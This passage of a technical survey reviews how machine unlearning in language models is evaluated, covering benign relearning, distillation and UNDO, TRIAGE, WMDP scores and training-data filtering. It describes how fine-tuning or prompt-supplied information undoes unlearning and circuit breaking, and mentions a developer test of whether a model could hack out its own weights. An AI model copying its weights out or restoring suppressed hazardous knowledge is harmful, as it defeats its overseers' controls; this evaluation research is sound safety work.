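In both experiments, more than 70% of attempts recovered the missing name or title when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. It may have removed more of the information, or it may have damaged the model so much that a little retraining could not repair it. Longer retraining didn't always help, and for *TOFU* it eventually made recovery less likely.

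In another experiment, they trained a model until it had memorized text from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, had it unlearn that text, and then retrained it on descriptions of the main characters written by GPT-4. The descriptions gave general facts about the characters and contained no text from the novel, but retraining on them restored the model's ability to complete sentences from the novel word for word.

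Hu and colleagues also recovered answers about hazardous biology by retraining on public articles. In one example, a GPT-4 grader scored the answers for relevance, giving the original model an 8, the unlearned model a 1 and the relearned model an 8. The unlearned model's answer was close to gibberish, so part of the rise may only mean that the model could write sentences again.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that sentence structure matters more to benign relearning than a shared topic, which plays only a limited role. Hu and colleagues had attributed the effect to related subject matter. On the newer account, a forget set with very uniform sentences trains the model to suppress a sentence pattern, and training on other sentences with that pattern can undo the suppression. For example, questions about where some unrelated people were born might bring back the forgotten authors'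 birthplaces. The paper proposes varying the sentence structure of the forget set, which in its experiments consistently reduced benign relearning, sped up forgetting and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

If this is right, a tester who chooses retraining text only by topic may miss the text that would recover the most. Retraining may have worked so well for Deeb and Roger because their retraining questions had the same form as their test questions. That doesn't weaken their result, since the recovered facts were in the weights either way.

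### Matching the reference's answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a model can give the same answers as a retrained reference yet relearn much faster than the reference. A comparison based on answers alone would miss this difference.

They trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean text. The reference model had the same design but trained only on the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the reference in both languages by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

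$$\text{KL} = \sum_{y} p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference and the fine-tuned model assign to each next token $y$ after the text $x$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every probability, and in this experiment it fell close to zero. The bilingual model's outputs then showed as little knowledge of Korean as the reference's did.

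Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean, and the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. The result was the same in arithmetic, where the reference knew addition and subtraction and the other model had also learned multiplication and division.

A third model started from random weights and also learned to imitate the reference. It relearned at close to the reference's speed, so imitation itself does not speed up relearning, and the bilingual model's head start must have come from its old weights.

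Relearning experiments compare how quickly a model relearns a capability with how quickly a model that never had it learns it, so they can test whole capabilities, which the split-fact design can't. They also separate the weight-based and behavioural versions of the retraining standard. The bilingual model met the behavioural version almost perfectly, but anyone able to fine-tune it could still tell it apart from the reference model.

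### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Starting from random weights is also the basis of a possible remedy. Lee and colleagues first suppressed a capability with a standard unlearning method, then trained a network with random weights to imitate the suppressed model's outputs on ordinary text. Companies already use this kind of training, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The new network learns only from the old one's predictions, so it shouldn't acquire knowledge that doesn't affect them.

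The experiments tested this with three unlearning methods. Every copy relearned the lost capability more slowly than the model it imitated, and some were nearly as slow as the reference. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, perhaps because RMU had suppressed the capability poorly to begin with. Before copying, the RMU model scored 62% on the arithmetic it should have kept and 6.8% on the arithmetic it should have lost. At the same stage, a model trained to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted material scored 80% and 1.3%.

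Copying into a fresh network costs a lot because the network has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights are unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ none of the original weights remain. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed model until it works again. More damage slows relearning, but repairing it requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

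The evidence is thinner for larger models. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, using questions about hazardous knowledge. UNDO made relearning harder, but scores on general exam questions were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They think the repair stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but they haven't shown that longer repair would fix the problem.

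### Relearning in a broken model

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied one relearning test to 11 unlearning methods on each of four models. They retrained each unlearned model on a small sample of the forget set, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, along with general exam questions. The table gives accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. ATU ("align-then-unlearn") had almost no effect in this experiment.

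| Model and method | Target questions | General questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ATU | 57.0% → 57.0% → 57.2% | 65.7% → 65.7% → 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 57.0% → 29.4% → 56.8% | 65.7% → 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 57.0% → 25.6% → 25.6% | 65.7% → 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent | 54.6% → 24.5% → 41.0% | 60.4% → 26.3% → 54.5% |

RMU gives the clearest sign of suppression. After retraining, the target score returned almost to its original level while the general score hardly moved. The retraining sample may have taught the model some answers, but it is small and unlikely to cover much of the 3,260-question test.

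The other two Llama results show why a small recovery can be misleading. After ATU, the model had nothing to recover because it had never lost the knowledge. After gradient ascent, the scores on the target and on everything else both stayed at the level of guessing. A paper that reported only the change after relearning could present either model as resistant to relearning.

Gradient ascent had also broken Zephyr, but after the extra training its target score rose by 16.5 percentage points and its general score by 28. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that the training had partly repaired the model rather than restored the targeted knowledge. This was the only such case in their data. The result doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, since a repaired model may regain access to old facts as well as guess better. A comparison model that had never learned the material would have helped separate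 these effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

TRIAGE itself looks for signs of damage inside the model. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, it estimates

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the text $x$. A large value means that a small change to that weight would noticeably affect the predictions. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate how much these values change after unlearning for the forget set, for related texts the model should keep, and for general text.

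In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the values for the forget set by 7.05% and those for general text by only 0.24%. Relearning tended to reverse the effects of methods with this pattern. Large changes on general text indicated a broken model. Across the 11 methods, larger changes on the forget set were associated with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65), though 11 results is a small sample. Ataee and Triantafillou also point out that the measure can't be used to distinguish removal from suppression.

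In other recent studies, fine-tuning on the retain set, or even a single step of fine-tuning, reportedly brought back forgotten knowledge. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an unrelated purpose might therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

### Where the knowledge came from, and what came back

Recovering a fact doesn't show which text the model learned it from. If a model unlearns one encyclopedia and can again give the year Juan Carlos became king after relearning, it may have originally learned the year from other documents. For a deletion request, the fair comparison is therefore with a model that was retrained without the deleted text and then went through the same relearning.

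A relearning test also detects only the kind of knowledge it scores. Suppose a model has unlearned the bread recipe from the earlier section, and a tester retrains it on other recipes from the same cookbook. When asked which flour the baker toasts, the model now picks "rye" from four options, but when given the phrase "no warmer than a sleeping", it continues with words the author never wrote. It has recovered the method but, as far as this prompt can show, not the author's wording. Another model might recite the whole paragraph but be unable to say which flour the baker toasts.

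Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice questions would detect the first model's recovery but not the recitation. The *Order of the Phoenix* experiment looked for memorized sentences, so a similar test of the recipe would detect the recitation but not the first model's recovery. To find out what returned, the tester has to score recitation and content separately before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. A surrogate set could supply some of the content questions. The tester also has to run the same tests on the comparison model, because a model that had never seen this recipe might start comparing the water to a cat after training on enough of the author's other recipes.

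## Tests on hazardous knowledge

A publisher may accept a model that explains a method in its own words, but a safety team wants to prevent such explanations because it cares about what someone could do with the model's help. Publishing a full test of what the model could help someone do would also help attackers, so many papers on unlearning for safety use a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released with RMU.

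### What WMDP asks

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants first described how someone might misuse a language model in each field, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to make.

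The WMDP benchmark leaves out the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues chose facts that are close to that knowledge, lead up to it or form part of it, and they dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. A low score is therefore supposed to indicate that a model has also lost the dangerous knowledge that the benchmark does not test.

Li and colleagues checked whether the published biology questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. They used 122 other biology questions, which they had left out of the published set as too sensitive and kept private. Zephyr 7B's scores on the two sets were similar before unlearning and similarly low afterwards, so the proxy seems to work for other facts of the same kind. But both sets were written through the same process, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on a different kind of task.

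The unlearning method uses none of the test questions. Its forget set consists of research papers for biology and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. The tester then gives the model WMDP, on which random guessing scores 25%, and checks for damage with MMLU, an exam in the same format that covers 57 subjects, from law to virology. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would justify the damage.

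### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In the original results, RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU also lowered the larger Yi 34B's biology score from 75.3% to 30.7%. Three older methods lowered Zephyr's biology and cybersecurity scores less than RMU did, and reduced its MMLU score more.

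After the correction for guessing from the previous section, the share of biology questions that Zephyr could answer without guessing fell from about 52% to about 8%. Luck alone doesn't explain the remaining 8%, because Zephyr's uncorrected score was still above the range of 22.6% to 27.4% that random guessing on 1,273 questions would produce about 95% of the time.

More recent figures come from three papers from November 2026. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested variants of RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran several older methods and compared them with its own, UUE-L. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) introduced LOCUS, which looks for the parts of the network that matter most to the target and changes only those. The WMDP figures in the table are averages over biology and cybersecurity, except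 in the last row, which also includes chemistry.

| Source | Model and method | WMDP | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, RMU | 53.9% → 29.7% | MMLU 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, variant of RMU | 54.4% → 25.6% | MMLU 58.4% → 55.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent | 54.5% → 24.5% | MMLU 60.8% → 24.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, RMU | 54.5% → 35.6% | MMLU 60.8% → 42.4% |
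| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, UUE-L | 54.5% → 34.5% | MMLU 60.8% → 49.3% |
| Das and Roy | Qwen3 8B, LOCUS | 62.1% → 38.9% | 95.8% kept, over several tests |

Gradient ascent got the lowest WMDP score by leaving a model that guesses at everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low score alone is poor evidence of selective forgetting.

Their RMU model also did much worse on MMLU than the original model. This may be partly because they focused on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where the side effects are greatest. In the original paper, RMU reduced Zephyr's score in college biology only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but its score in virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is the level of guessing. If all 57 subjects count equally, the drop in virology lowers the average by less than half a point, even though a medical student would notice it immediately.

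MMLU can also miss changes unrelated to exam subjects. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. Dang and colleagues deliberately changed how Zephyr classified sentiment by using a direction associated with positive sentiment instead. The model then scored 26.5% on WMDP and 54.8% on MMLU, close to the 25.4% and 55.8% it scored with a random direction. But it recognized only 43.9% of negative sentences from film reviews as negative, compared with 82.5% before unlearning and 77.1% with the random direction.

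Das and Roy got a better trade-off, but with less forgetting. After correction for guessing, Qwen's accuracy was still about 19%, down from 49%. Letting the method change 5% of the weights instead of 1% lowered the WMDP score only from 41.2% to 38.8%, while the share of general ability retained fell from 96.1% to 91.8%.

### What an ignorant model would score

Random guessing gives the 25% baseline, but a model with no relevant knowledge can score higher by using clues in the options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right.

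Three language models also answered the questions from the options alone, without seeing the question text. All three were correct on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, and these were discarded, leaving 868. If the models had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been correct on about 20.

A score of 31% is therefore hard to interpret. After RMU, Zephyr still seemed to answer 8 questions in 100 without guessing, but it may have relied on clues in the options rather than on knowledge of biology. A retrained reference model, never trained on the hazardous papers but still able to spot a long answer, might well score above 31%. If so, the unlearned model is scoring lower than missing knowledge would explain, perhaps because RMU disrupts its processing of anything that resembles the topic.

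O'Brien and colleagues also added documents containing deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to reduce models' knowledge of the topic even further. But models that had never learned the topic often scored higher. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting clues in the test.

Their main remedy was a version of the test that doesn't list the answer options, so the model can't compare them. For 1,076 of the questions, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

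### Models that never read the material

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tests an alternative to unlearning, which is to filter unwanted texts out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the full dataset for some models and a filtered version for others.

The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The researchers removed all the flagged documents from the main phase of training, about 8% of the documents in that phase. For the shorter final phase, they tried two versions. One again removed everything flagged, and the other passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which cleared roughly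 half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

When the test showed no answer options, the filtered models scored at chance on biology. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers also compared them with models that had trained on everything and then undergone *circuit breaking*, a method related to RMU that turns the activations on hazardous text away from their usual direction. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models, which had never trained on the hazardous text, scored slightly higher than the circuit-broken ones. The unlearned models in the *TOFU* comparison likewise revealed less than the reference model did.

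The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and report that they resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had no such knowledge to recover and could only learn the material from scratch.

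The models would eventually learn the hazardous knowledge. The researchers say 10,000 training steps isn't very much, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run many more. They expect the shortage of good training text to be a bigger obstacle, citing the cost of making WMDP. They also say nobody yet knows how much effort it would take to assemble an effective set of dangerous texts.

Other reasons for caution are that the models were small and not trained as chatbots, and that the researchers stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a model that already exists, but it adds little cost for a company already about to train its next model.

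### From questions to a capability

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help with one, because a model can know many facts and still be unable to combine them into a sequence of steps.

The argument is sensible, but it depends on the score reflecting what the model knows. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. Deeb and Roger's relearning experiments and TRIAGE, described in the previous section, also suggest that the score can miss knowledge the model retains.

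Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU removes knowledge. They trained a simple classifier to pick the right answers from an unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. But they also found that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity score, and they acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. They respond that they designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before customers get access. The low score therefore describes the model as the company serves it, and is weak evidence of what knowledge remains in the weights.

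Even if a model has lost the tested facts, those facts may not represent the field. The biology forget set includes the papers from which Li and colleagues wrote the questions. A method could in principle remove what the model learned from those papers, lower its score to 25%, and leave intact what it learned about the same subject from other sources. Results on the private questions suggest that RMU removes somewhat more than that, though some of those questions may be based on the same papers.

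The keyword filter flagged about one in twelve documents in a pretraining collection of 500 billion tokens. Many of those documents must have been harmless, but the 24,453 papers are evidently a small sample of the biology text in a model's training data.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's biology questions measure factual knowledge related to the risk, while real assistance may require a model to interpret images or use tools. Some of the questions cover practical know-how, such as laboratory troubleshooting, but choosing an explanation from a list is easier than diagnosing the problem without one. The cybersecurity questions come closer to testing a skill, since many require the model to read code or network data.

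Suppose a project has ten steps that must all work, and a model gives good advice on each step 90% of the time. The chance of completing the project is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If unlearning lowers the rate for each step to 80%, the chance falls to 11%, so a modest loss of knowledge looks very effective. But if the model can recognize a failed step and try it once more, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole project succeeds 66% of the time. That is nearly twice the success rate of the more knowledgeable model that can't troubleshoot.

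Li and colleagues reply to a different objection, that knowledge hardly matters because materials and equipment are the real obstacle to an attack. They expect automation and outsourcing to reduce that obstacle, and argue that some kinds of knowledge help people get past it. This is a good reason to care about knowledge, but a multiple-choice score still doesn't measure what a model can do with it.

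Papers on "capability unlearning" can blur this distinction. In Das and Roy's paper, the capability score for a question $x$ with $K$ options is

$$s(x) = z_{y^*}(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \ne y^*} z_y(x),$$

where $z_y(x)$ is the raw score that the model gives to option $y$, and $y^*$ is the correct option. It measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong ones. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a model could lose this preference and still be able to plan or troubleshoot.

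Das and Roy also measured how much the directions in a model's activations that represent hazardous knowledge overlap with those that matter for general tasks. To find the hazardous directions, they paired hazardous questions with harmless ones on the same topic and identified the directions that separate the two. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the general directions entirely contain the hazardous ones), the overlap was between about 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the model and the field.

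This means some selective unlearning may be possible, but it also suggests why forgetting more does more damage to the model's other abilities. Some of what the model uses to answer a hazardous question is ordinary science. The measurement can't show how much of an actual attack a model could reconstruct from that science, which is the concern in the toxic-molecule example from Cooper, Bogen and colleagues in the first section.

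### Information supplied in the prompt

A language model can use information in its prompt as well as in its weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limits every form of unlearning, including exact removal. If a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, the model can behave as though it had never forgotten it. The paper calls this *ununlearning* and concludes that developers will still need filters that block impermissible content while the model is in use.

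O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking still did badly. No safeguard in the study withstood a combination of further training and supplied information.

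Suppression can therefore limit a model's use of hazardous information supplied in a prompt, which removal can't. A model that never learned a subject can still read about it in the prompt, whereas one trained to perform poorly on the subject will perform poorly even when the prompt contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using both, and in their tests the combination generally resisted a wider range of attacks than either alone.

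If a non-expert can answer these questions by reading the abstract, a model that reads English can too, so the result may not be very worrying. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that when a model with search tools could find information online, its user could usually find it too, so the model adds little. This seems right for looking up a single fact. It is less convincing when a user has technical papers but can't follow them, because the user needs help understanding them. Neither the abstract test nor WMDP covers that case.

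The same property can help a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for unlearning, in which the public gets the unlearned model and approved researchers get the original. Either arrangement would let virologists and security staff keep access to the knowledge they need for legitimate work.

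### Tests of whole tasks

Developers also test whether a model can help with a dangerous project from start to finish. Li and colleagues describe such tests, including one of whether a model could hack well enough to copy its own weights out of a company's computers. They built WMDP partly because these tests are private, need a lot of manual work and cover only a few specific routes to harm. A model that fails them may still be able to help someone cause harm by a route they don't cover.

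WMDP and task-based tests cover each other's weaknesses. WMDP samples a whole field with little effort, which makes it practical for comparing dozens of versions of an unlearning method, but it doesn't test whether the model can carry out a task. A task-based test measures that capability directly, but only in a small number of cases. If a model scores low on WMDP after unlearning but still completes a hazardous task, the task result should outweigh the score. If it fails the task, the tester still has to ask whether the task was a fair sample.

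Developers' statements in 2025 were about capability in this wider sense. Anthropic, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Neither company claimed in these statements to have removed the knowledge.

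Several developers also mentioned that year filtering harmful content out of their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much they had filtered, or how they had judged the result. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether filtering had changed what those models could do.

### Would filtering work for hacking?

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering brought the score on a specialized set of biology facts down to chance. O'Brien and colleagues didn't give the models practical tasks, so the score may overstate how much filtering reduces a capability. They suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. They proposed this to explain why filtering out toxic text does not reliably make models safer. Filtering may also work less well for hacking, because much of the knowledge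 behind it is spread across all the training text about computers.

Much of what a model needs for hacking is the ability to understand how programs work, find mistakes in unfamiliar code and keep trying when something fails. Developers have good reason to improve these abilities because customers want them for ordinary programming.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains the same model twice, once on all the data and once with texts about attacks filtered out. The first version scores 85% on a hacking test and the second scores 75%. An older model scored 40%. Filtering therefore removed less than a quarter of the gain over the older model.

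The remaining skill could come from neighbouring knowledge, or the filter could have missed a lot, since attack techniques also appear in bug reports, course notes and discussions among defenders. A tester could distinguish these explanations by testing the model on facts that appear only in writing about attacks. If the model couldn't answer and still scored 75% on the hacking test, the skill must have come from elsewhere. If it could answer, the filter had missed some of that writing. Some of WMDP's cybersecurity questions could be used for this, if the tester left out those that a good programmer could work out.

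Unlearning would face the same limit. A method that perfectly removed the influence of the filtered texts from the first model would produce something like the second, and would also leave the score at about 75%. If the remaining skill came from ordinary programming, lowering the score much further would mean removing some ordinary programming ability too.
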